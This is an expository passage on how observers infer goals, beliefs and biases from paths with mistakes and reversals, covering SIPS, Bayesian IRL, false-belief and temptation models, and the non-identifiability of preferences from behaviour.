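Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly compared their method with Bayesian IRL, which computes a Boltzmann policy for each goal and applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions. Computing the policy requires estimating the states' values in advance. This is easy in a taxi problem with 125 states, but two of the other test problems have about 100,000 states and a fourth has about 10³⁰. They therefore ran two versions of Bayesian IRL. The unbiased version estimated values from a random sample of states. The "oracle" version concentrated on the states that the test paths would visit, which no real observer could know in advance.

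The most revealing tests used a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which the agent wants one of three coloured gems and each key opens only one door. In one example, the agent picks up a key, opens a door, and then has to turn back for a second key to reach the blue gem. SIPS at first rates yellow the most likely goal, then switches to blue when the agent turns back. People who watched the same path did likewise, and their judgements correlated with SIPS's at r = 0.99. The oracle version still rates yellow the most likely after the turn (r = 0.80), because under Boltzmann noise an agent that wants yellow may well undo its own steps. Across ten paths, six of them flawed or failed, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle version. These judgements came from a small pilot study, with eight participants according to the main text and five according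 to the supplement.

In another example, the agent ignores two keys it needs and uses its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem, so it can never get any gem. SIPS had already inferred by then that the blue gem was the goal, and its inference did not change. The oracle version rated the red gem as more likely throughout, partly because that gem was close. It discounts future rewards, so it gives nearby goals higher values and predicts fewer errors in pursuing them. After the failure, its estimate stopped changing because no action could lead to any goal.

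SIPS does less well in the larger accuracy tests. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after one quarter and after three quarters of the path.

| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, unbiased | Bayesian IRL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
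| Block Words (5 goals) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The unbiased version did no better than guessing in Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it also took nearly an hour to start, compared with about three seconds for SIPS. But late in the path, the oracle version picked the right goal more often than SIPS in all four problems, though usually with less confidence. An older method called plan recognition as planning was often even more accurate, but it used up to 30 times the computation per step. It assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal, but this weakness rarely affected its results because most of these test problems didn't allow for irreversible failure.

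The test also favoured SIPS because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the flawed paths with the same bounded planner that SIPS assumes. When five volunteers played instead, three quarters of the way through each path SIPS ranked the true goal first for 79% of the paths in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words. These results better indicate how closely the bounded planner resembles a person, although five people is a very small sample.

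### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues extended this work to agents that can confuse their goal with something similar, stop planning too early, or do something other than what they planned. They used a separate error term for each of these mistakes.

Models that treat agents as mostly optimal can't explain how people lock themselves out of their own house. Suppose an agent in a maze makes a mistake that puts the gem it wants permanently out of reach. Making a goal impossible is the worst action for an agent with that goal, so the Boltzmann rule treats the mistake as strong evidence that the agent doesn't want the gem. An observer who allows for bad planning can instead treat it as a failed attempt to get the gem.

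Confusing the goal is a different kind of mistake. An agent that means to spell "pear" but is building "paer" is working towards a different arrangement of blocks, and each move is correct for that arrangement. Judging by the moves alone, the agent seems to have switched goals. But it still wants "pear", and it will rearrange the blocks once it notices the mistake.

M2, which fitted people's judgements of the aliens well, couldn't represent this properly either. After M2's agent switches goals, it is not especially likely to return to the old one, whereas a confused agent keeps its intended goal and returns to it. Because "paer" isn't a word, an agent is unlikely to want it for its own sake, which helps the observer recognise the mistake. If the agent had confused "pear" with "reap", the observer would have had no such clue until the agent began to correct itself.

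Each error term covers cases that the others explain badly. Without goal errors, the model can only explain "paer" as bad planning, a series of slips or a sign that the agent wants another word. The model also can't easily explain an agent that locks itself out unless it includes planning errors.

### How long the detour lasts

The length of a detour also helps distinguish a slip from a bad plan, as when someone who has forgotten their keys turns back after one step or only at the bus stop. Suppose someone slips on 5% of their steps and sets off with a bad plan on 2% of their trips. One wrong step is then 2.5 times as likely to be a slip as a bad plan. Two wrong steps in a row would take two slips, with a probability of 0.25%, but still only one bad plan, so a bad plan is now 8 times as likely. After three wrong steps, it is 160 times as likely.

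The same reasoning suggests that Boltzmann noise is good enough for a detour of one or two steps. Such a detour is only slightly worse than the best path, so random noise easily accounts for it and the observer doesn't need to model the plan. The bounded planner is most useful when the mistake is long or irreversible.

This clue is limited because a single lapse can last for many steps, as when the woman walks past the station entrance while distracted. A more serious problem for an observer who suspects a change of goal is that adopting a new goal and giving in to temptation each explain any number of steps with a single unlikely event. A long detour rules out a run of independent slips, but the observer can't tell whether the person who turned round at the bus stop has forgotten their keys or decided to stay at home until they see what that person does back at the door.

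### Bounded planners since 2025

The bounded planner hasn't replaced Boltzmann noise. Ying and colleagues' 2025 model of learning from others uses a planner to work out the cost of each option, then applies the Boltzmann rule to those costs. The observer benefits from a fast planner, but the agent's mistakes are still random errors in choosing an action.

Other recent models apply the rule to whole plans. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models how people infer goals from bodily movements such as stacking blocks or jumping between platforms. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with the kinetic energy of its movements. The model fitted people's judgements better than several simpler rules and a vision-language model did. But applying the rule to whole plans still penalises a long detour. Four steps to the locked door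 and four back add eight steps to the plan and lower its probability by a factor of exp(8β), the same factor as for four separate errors of two steps each. Plan recognition as planning uses a similar rule, which is why, in the maze where the agent turned back for a second key, it was slow to lower the high probability it had assigned early on to the yellow gem. Shah and colleagues' planner also produces only plans that reach the goal, so their model doesn't cover failed plans.

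*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one noise term for choosing a strategy and another for carrying it out, so it allows for a poor choice of strategy separately from clumsy execution. A robot watches a person do a task one to three times. A vision-language model proposes short programs describing what the person intended, and a planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each. The robot's success rate on new layouts and objects was higher than that of methods that planned with a vision-language model alone, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the two noise terms.

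Some methods also infer how far ahead a particular person plans. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* inferred the amount of computation an agent does together with its goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth vary from moment to moment. They trained several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, which were 2, 3, 5 and 10 for people crossing a simulated road. Another component then learned which mixture of the policies best predicted people's actions in each situation. The method correctly predicted 65% of actions for 52 pedestrians and 72% for 47 drivers on a simulated motorway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. These figures can't be compared with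 those for SIPS, because the method infers rewards rather than picking one goal from a list. The improvement does suggest that a single fixed planning depth is too simple even for one person on one journey.

An observer can learn how far ahead someone plans only in situations where it affects what they do. If the key in the corridor lay on the way to the door, an agent with a budget of 4 and one with a budget of 25 would both set off to the right. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing such situations as a design problem. The researchers simulated planners that look one, two or three steps ahead in a game where players pay to uncover hidden rewards in a branching tree, and calculated how much each tree was expected to reveal about the planner. Some trees distinguished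 the planners well, others left their behaviour ambiguous, and no tree was best by every measure.

An observer with enough examples may not need a theory of the mistakes. *GRAIL* (2026) describes goal recognition that learns by imitation from flawed demonstrations. If people habitually take a detour on the way to a certain goal, the system learns the detour as part of how they pursue it, whereas methods that expect near-optimal behaviour would treat it as noise. In a grid world with four possible goals, one version identified the goal every time after seeing 30% of the path. This approach works for habitual mistakes but not for new ones, such as someone forgetting their keys for the first time, because there are no earlier examples to learn from.

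People can also describe their plans as they go. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses recordings of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, and the written reasoning of AI models playing the same games. The paper sorts the errors into wrong beliefs about how the game works, planning errors and execution errors. It defines an execution error as an input that differs from the operation the player intended, which is hard to establish from the moves alone. Correcting a wrong belief also differs from correcting a planning error, because the player has to replace the belief or the next plan will fail for the same reason.

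## False beliefs and temptation

An agent that plans perfectly can still walk the wrong way if it has a false belief about the world. It can also abandon a plan halfway because something closer has become more tempting. A model can predict both kinds of reversal while holding the agent's values constant, though whether giving in to temptation should count as a change of goal is debatable.

### Turning back with the same goal

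In the corridor, the agent that wants B and thinks the door is open sees the lock from position 10 and turns back for the key. Every step is right given what it believes at the time.

A plain MDP can't describe this agent, because it assumes that the agent always knows the state. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent updates its belief whenever it sees something:

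new belief(s) ∝ P(observation | s) × old belief(s)

At position 10, the agent always sees a lock if the door is locked and never sees one if it is open, so after one observation it knows whether the door is locked. Further away, it sees nothing and its belief doesn't change. The agent still chooses its actions by the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action is now an average over the states it considers possible.

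The observer has to work backwards to the goal and the belief at once. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the joint posterior as:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

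A *percept* is what the agent sees, and *desires* are the values it places on the possible outcomes. The factors, from right to left, cover what the observer assumed beforehand, what the agent could see from where it stood, how this changed its belief, and how sensible the action was given the new belief. The observer repeats the calculation at every step of a longer path. The observer finds the probability of a desire alone by adding the probabilities of all combinations that include it.

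In the corridor, let the observer start with even odds on A and B and a 10% probability that the agent thinks the door is open. With β = 2, the four steps to the door and three steps back have these probabilities:

| Goal | Belief at the start | Probability of the seven moves |
|---|---|---|
| B | The door is open | About 90% |
| B | The door is locked | About 1 in 10 million |
| A | Either | About 1 in 10 million |

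The observer ends up with odds of about 470,000 to 1 that the agent wants B and thought the door was open, even though this false belief seemed unlikely at first. The earlier observer, who didn't allow for a false belief, could do no better than even odds between A and B.

An agent can reasonably try the door without being sure that it is open. With the key at position 1, reaching B takes 6 steps if the agent tries the door and finds it open, 24 if it finds it locked, and 16 if it fetches the key first. Trying the door is therefore better on average if the chance that it is open is above about 44%. An agent that puts the chance at 50% is making a sensible choice, and it would be harsh to call its belief false if the door turns out to be locked. The observer can hardly tell this agent from one that was 90% sure, because the seven moves are only about 1.1 times as probable for the more confident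 agent.

The place where the agent turns is more informative. If it turns at position 8, it has seen nothing new, and an agent that wants B and thinks the door is open should keep going. A false belief doesn't help explain that turn, so the observer must again weigh random errors against a new goal.

### The food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns round and goes back to the Korean one.

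Sixteen people from the MIT subject pool watched short animations of such walks, which also showed the area the student could see at each step. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. For this walk, they thought that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably there. The truck they thought he wanted most never appears in the animation, so a rule that picks the goal from the things an agent approaches can't give this answer.

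Small changes to the story altered the judgements much as the model predicted. When the far spot turned out to be empty and the student came back, participants couldn't tell whether he had hoped for Mexican or Lebanese food. When he went straight to the Korean truck, they drew weaker conclusions, because he had passed up the chance to look. Some animations ended with him pausing as the far spot came into view. If a truck was there, participants took the pause as weak evidence that he had wanted a different one.

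The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the agent knows where every truck is. NoCost allows for false beliefs but assumes that the agent doesn't care how far it walks. MotionHeuristic predicts the ratings from the agent's movement towards or away from each spot, using weights fitted to the data, and doesn't represent mental states. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings. The last column comes from a second experiment.

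| Model | What the agent likes | What it believed at the start | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief does badly even at inferring what the agent likes, which isn't directly about beliefs. An agent that knew the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to go round the building. NoCost fails because the walk is evidence of a strong desire only if walking is a nuisance.

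MotionHeuristic predicts the belief ratings as well as the full model does. Its predictions fall mostly into two clusters with little variation inside them, so it seems only to sort the walks into two kinds. Still, the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer the more complicated theory. The full model is preferable because it does well on both questions with the same few assumptions. The 73 walks in the analysis fall into only seven types, and within a type the model's predictions about what the agent likes had essentially no relation to people's ratings.

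In the second experiment, an agent looked for lunch among three carts, and 176 participants had to work out where each cart was. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one case the agent looked at the north spot, then the west spot, and came back to the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west and C was in the east. The agent must have passed up B hoping to find A, and then found A closed. Participants could learn about the world from this reversal because they already knew the agent's preferences.

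The model assumes that the agent's desires stay constant throughout a walk. Participants rated only the student's likings and beliefs, so they could not answer that he had changed his mind about lunch. The researchers also left out five walks that made no sense for a rational agent. The results therefore show that people can readily explain a reversal by a false belief, but not how often they would choose that explanation over a change of goal.

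Baker and colleagues point out another way to describe the student's walk. People might say he went round the building to get to the Mexican truck, or to see what was parked there. On the second description, he turned because he had seen what he came to see. The model has no separate variable for wanting to find something out, but it still produces such behaviour. If the building had a window closer than the corner, the modelled student would in some cases go to the window first, because seeing what is parked there is enough for him to choose a truck.

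### Wrong about how the controls work

The student is wrong about where things are, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) mentions a driver skidding on an icy road and a player hitting a tennis ball into the net. In MDP terms, these agents are wrong about the probabilities of moving between states.

A false belief can make someone reverse course repeatedly. In one simulation, a user steers a point towards a target with arrow keys. The keys control acceleration, but the user acts as if they controlled speed and there were no inertia. The point overshoots the target, the user steers back, and it overshoots again. An observer who assumes that the user understands the controls would think the user keeps changing their mind about where to go.

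Reddy and colleagues propose a method that starts with tasks whose goals the observer already knows. For each possible set of beliefs about the controls, it calculates how valuable each action would seem to a user with those beliefs, and then how probable the user's actual choices would be. It keeps the beliefs that make the choices most probable. The observer can then use those beliefs to infer the user's goals in new tasks.

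One task isn't enough to recover a user's beliefs, even when the goal is known. If the user has only ever tried to reach one target, the belief that every key leads straight there would perfectly explain every key press. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain different behaviour for each one. The method can in principle work when the goals are unknown, but in practice the researchers usually found it too hard to recover the right beliefs. When they simulated users who were wrong about what the keys did, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

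They also tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft and chose the real action that came closest to that result. With its help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

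This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. With the assistant, the craft flew about 30% more slowly on average, which might help any player. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how a system behaves but plan with a simplified version of it because the real one is too complicated to think through quickly. The players would then have a planning problem instead of a false belief, but their key presses could look much the same.

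### The cafe and the donut shop

An agent with accurate beliefs may still abandon its plan. Evans and colleagues, whose example of the reluctant smoker appeared earlier, model this with *hyperbolic discounting*. To discount a reward is to value it less the longer one has to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward at a delay of d is its full value multiplied by

1 / (1 + kd)

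where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and the delay in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, it takes the $100. The extra day matters a great deal when the money is within reach and hardly at all a month ahead. With exponential discounting, which reduces a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay, the preference would never reverse.

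Alice, one of Evans and colleagues' agents, is choosing between a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to her starting point, and D2 is on the way to the cafe. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the cafe but ends up in D2. If she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to D1, so neither goal explains her whole walk.

A constant set of values can produce this. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice and a meal at the cafe is worth 18, with k = 1 and each step taking one unit of time. (These numbers are illustrative and ignore the effort of walking.) D1 is 6 steps away, D2 is 7 and the cafe is 9.

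| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.4 (at D1) | 1.8 |
| Three steps from D2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Two steps from D2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One step from D2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Alice values the cafe more than D2 until she is almost at D2's door. Both values rise as she walks, but the value of the closer reward rises faster.

Alice is a *naive* agent. When she plans, she assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, so she expects to walk past the donut shop. Beth has the same tastes, but she is a *sophisticated* agent, who correctly predicts how she will feel at each point on the way. She knows that the short route ends in D2, so she considers a longer one that avoids it. If that route takes 11 steps, the cafe is worth 18/12 = 1.5 to her at the start, more than the 1.4 for going straight to D1, so she takes it. If it takes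 12 steps, she goes to D1 instead.

An observer can infer a narrow range for the cafe's value from Alice's reversal. With these distances and k = 1, the cafe must be worth more than about 14, or she would have gone to D1, and less than 20, or she would have resisted. But an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values starts out less probable than one that works for many. In Evans and colleagues' own version, the inferred explanation is either that Alice's choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the cafe somewhat more than the donuts.

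Counting choices can therefore give the wrong answer about what someone likes. In another example, an agent goes to a donut shop twice and to the cafe once, taking Beth's longer route to the cafe. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. The long detour is hard to explain unless the agent is trying to avoid temptation, and such an agent would be expected to give in on the other days. A model without this kind of discounting treats the cafe trip as noise and infers that the agent prefers donuts. The probability of 0.59 is far from certainty, and it would be higher if the prior made very noisy behaviour less likely.

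Beth's route can also be explained without temptation. It passes a noodle shop, which is closed in one version of the example. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. To an observer who thinks she believed the shop was open, her walk is most probable if she likes noodles very much. If she knew it was closed, the observer can't tell from her walk whether she likes noodles.

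In three experiments, people interpreted the same walks. In one, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate knowledge and had seen it choose the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote explanations in their own words, and they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Some wrote that the agent didn't know about the closer donut shop, liked the other one better, or had found the noodle shop closed. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest for each walk. So people recognise temptation, but they don't seem to think of it first unless they already know what the agent usually prefers.

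In the remaining experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said whether the agent preferred the cafe or the donut shop. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. But 54% of 50 is a 27 to 23 split, which could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that people didn't simply count choices, since most would then have picked the donut shop.

### Is giving in a change of goal?

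One argument that Alice's goal never changed is that a single set of values and a single discount rate predict her whole walk, including the place where she gives in. If she starts from the same place tomorrow, she will set out for the cafe again. Evans and colleagues therefore treat the undiscounted values as her preferences and the discounting as a bias that keeps her from acting on them. Beth's behaviour supports this view. She walks further to avoid the donuts, which suggests that she doesn't regard her craving at the shop door as a good guide to what she wants. The smoker who wishes to quit regards the craving for the next cigarette in the same way.

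But at the door of D2, Alice is trying to get a donut, which is all that having a goal means in these models. She isn't wrong about anything there, and she is doing what she means to do. Evans and colleagues write that on the thirtieth day the agent "switches to preferring" the $100. The modeller also decides that the undiscounted values are the real ones. Alice's movements don't show that her preference from a distance deserves more weight than her preference up close. Someone who plans for years to run a marathon and quits after a week of training may have given in to the comfort of the sofa, or may have found out that they never wanted to run one.

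The two sides can agree on the mathematics. Alice's destination changes, but the values she uses to choose it don't. Someone predicting her next few steps should use the destination, while someone choosing a restaurant for her next week needs the values. Keeping these two quantities separate matters more than agreeing on what "goal" means. An observer shouldn't count her turn as evidence for a high switch probability. A goal switch in M2 can happen anywhere, but Alice reverses close to donut shops, so a model that treats her reversals as random switches can't predict where the next one will be.

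### Working out beliefs from a known goal

In the experiment with the food carts, people could infer what the agent had seen because they knew what it wanted. Economists have used the same idea on real decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026) review methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from choices in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that choices alone generally don't determine both. To get around this, economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes preferences easier to infer but rules out false beliefs. If the observer knows the reward instead, it becomes possible to infer the beliefs.

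Their example is a study of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, gave winning a service game a reward of 1 and losing it a reward of 0. The server chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The researchers then made two estimates for each pairing of players:

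1. From the results of the serves, they estimated how likely a serve in each direction was to land in and to win the point, given the score and the directions of recent serves.
2. From the server's choices, they estimated what the server would have to believe about those probabilities for the choices to make sense.

The two estimates differed, though they would have agreed if players had accurate beliefs and served as well as possible. Choosing the best direction at every point would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, until Djokovic adapted. Random error explained little of the players' choices. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players served badly mainly because they were wrong about their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they couldn't work out the best serve.

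The conclusion depends on how far ahead the players were thinking. The researchers modelled a server who thinks only about the current serve, one who thinks to the end of the point and one who plans for the whole game, and each model implies different beliefs. Andy Murray won about 72% of his service games against Djokovic. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices make sense only if his beliefs implied that he would win just 58%. If he was thinking only to the end of the point, the implied figure is 72%. Across ten pairings of top players, thinking to the end of the point fitted best in four, thinking only about the current serve in three and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted best.

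Even when the goal is known, a false belief and a planning limit can explain the same behavior. The assumed reward could also be wrong. If a player enjoys winning a point with a spectacular serve, some of what looks like a false belief may be a preference for playing that way.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together since 2025

Several recent systems extend this approach from grids and trucks to videos, pictures and text. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests one on 600 questions about videos of a person looking for things in a simulated home. For each question, the system compares possible combinations of a goal and a belief about where an object might still be, and it updates the belief whenever the person looks into a container. A language model supplies the probability of each action given the goal and the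 belief, so nobody has to write a planner for household tasks. The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. Its largest language model dates from 2024, and a newer one might well narrow the gap.

The system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses an explicit planner and builds a model of the situation and the agent from a description and images. It then infers the agent's goals and beliefs, and how hard each action is, with an extension of SIPS, the algorithm that tracks guesses about an agent's plans. Inferring difficulty matters for reversals because an agent may turn back after finding a route harder than it looked. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) models beliefs that change over time and affect one another. Since real data rarely record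 what people believed, it learns without such labels by finding the beliefs that best explain what people saw and did.

In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), other researchers add the social setting by having the observer infer people's relationship as well as their desires and their beliefs about their surroundings. A person who walks up to some food and then leaves it may know that it belongs to someone else. A model that ignores other people would have to attribute the person's leaving to a dislike of the food or a mistake.

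Ying and colleagues tested their model of learning from others with a treasure-hunt game. At each step, participants could explore alone or pay a smaller cost to watch another player, who knew where to find the amulets that open the way to the treasure. The model infers the other player's goal and beliefs together and stops watching when watching another step is no longer worth the cost. The number of steps it watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. People watched slightly longer than the model, perhaps because they suspected that the other player's last step was a mistake.

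## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Each of the models so far rules out some explanations in advance. M2 leaves out false beliefs, and the food-truck model leaves out changes of goal. An observer who allows for both can find that a false belief and a change of goal predict exactly the same actions.

### Two explanations of one path

Take the bare corridor again, without the door and the key. The agent walks four steps towards B, from position 6 to position 10, and then three steps back to 7. Suppose there is a cafe at each end, and compare two complete histories:

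- *Changed goal.* The agent wants to reach B for the first four steps. At position 10 it changes its mind, and from then on it wants to reach A. Its beliefs are accurate throughout.
- *False belief.* The agent wants coffee throughout, and it likes the cafe at B so much better that it would always go there if it could. At position 10 it misremembers the opening hours and becomes certain that B has closed. B is in fact open, but the agent now heads for A.

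Let both agents plan perfectly and choose their actions by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. In the first four steps, a step to the left would cost either agent two extra steps. In the last three, a step to the right would. Each of the seven moves therefore has a probability of 98.2% under both histories, and the whole path has a probability of about 88% under both. Bayes' rule then gives

P(changed goal | path) / P(false belief | path) = (0.88 / 0.88) × P(changed goal) / P(false belief)

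The likelihoods cancel, so seeing the path doesn't change the odds. If the observer started out thinking that the changed goal was four times as probable as the false belief, the odds are still 4 to 1. Another observer might start with odds of 4 to 1 the other way and would keep those too, and both would have calculated correctly.

Watching the agent walk the rest of the way to A doesn't help, because both histories predict that as well.

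### What more data can settle

Observers are often uncertain because they haven't seen enough behaviour. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether an agent's β is 1 or 2. With β = 1 the agent steps the wrong way about 12 times in 100, and with β = 2 about twice. After watching a hundred steps towards a known goal, the observer can usually tell which value is right.

Watching more trips down the corridor does not reveal whether the agent turns round because its goal changed or because it acquired a false belief. Suppose that before each step the agent changes its goal with probability h or acquires the false belief with probability m, and that whichever happens first lasts for the rest of the trip. After a thousand trips, the observer can estimate very precisely how often the agent turns round, but that frequency depends only on the sum h + m. If the sum is 0.05, the agent may always turn round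 because it changed its goal, always because it misremembered the opening hours, or sometimes for one reason and sometimes for the other.

When different explanations predict the same observations, more of the same data cannot separate them. This problem is called *non-identifiability*. Skalse and Abate (2025) write in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an agent's goals can stay ambiguous "even in the limit of infinite data".

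Theorists usually study the problem by assuming that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why this is a reasonable starting point. If an agent with a fixed policy keeps returning to every state, the observer can count how often it takes each action there, and these frequencies converge on the policy. Any uncertainty that remains once the policy is known is not due to a shortage of data.

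### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Both agents in the corridor plan perfectly, and the observer knows it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how the agent plans. They describe a person by a pair. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases, limits and mistakes. Mathematically, a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair explains the observed policy π if

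p(R) = π

The state can include everything that has happened so far, so π can describe a person who turns round halfway.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that knowing a policy π does not rule out any reward function R, because for any R and π there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores R and always returns π. If a woman who walks to the station every morning has a planner like this, she would walk there whatever she wanted, so her walk is no evidence of what she wants.

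This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. The *regret* of a helper's policy is the difference between the best result the helper could have achieved for the person and the actual result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, the regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The helper can't use the observed behaviour to rule out that reward function, because the behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

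A short calculation shows where the half comes from. If the best policy under the reward function with the most at stake is worth 10 and the worst is worth −10, the largest possible regret is 20. If the helper's policy is worth x, its regret is 10 − x. If the person instead wants exactly the opposite, every value changes sign, so the best policy is again worth 10, the helper's policy is worth −x, and its regret is 10 + x. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible regret. This is a worst case, and it doesn't predict how badly a helper would usually do.

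### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A planner that ignores what the person wants is a silly explanation. The usual remedy when many theories fit the data is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three silly explanations are among the simplest:

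| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing and simply behave this way. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | They always do exactly what they want. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | They always do what they most dislike. |

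A program for any of these pairs needs a description of π and a few extra lines. No pair that explains π can be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward function produces π. The pair must therefore contain all the information in π.

A believable explanation has to contain much more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate people's tastes from this bias, an explanation must specify how strong the bias is for chocolate, for wine and for everything else. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may judge differently on different occasions. This suggests that separating tastes from biases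 requires information that behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their case as a conjecture, because they can't prove it without a formal definition of a believable explanation, which nobody has.

They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a believable pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Replacing the reward function R with −R, and the planner with one that treats every reward function as its negative, leaves the policy unchanged because the two reversals cancel. The new description is hardly any longer. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't even tell whether people like or dislike the things they pursue.

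Opposite goals can also lead to the same action when the planning is sensible. The paper describes a poker player with a very strong hand, which her opponent can beat only if he holds two particular cards. He has been playing confidently, and she matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She would match the bet in either case because the opposite goals are combined with opposite beliefs about who will win.

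The three simple pairs don't help an observer tell whether someone's goal has changed. A person who wants nothing has no goal to change, and a person who wants whatever they are doing could be said to change goals at every step or never. Neither description distinguishes the woman who decides to visit a friend from the woman who goes back for her ticket.

### How much do the theorems depend on?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a believable pair takes one character and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as finding the largest number or reversing a sign take little code. Which languages count as reasonable is an open question. But designing a special language can't identify the right pair, because the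 designer would have to know it already.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if running time counts as well as length, the explanation that the person wants nothing is still among the simplest. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an observer could satisfy it by using one of those pairs for some states and another for the rest.

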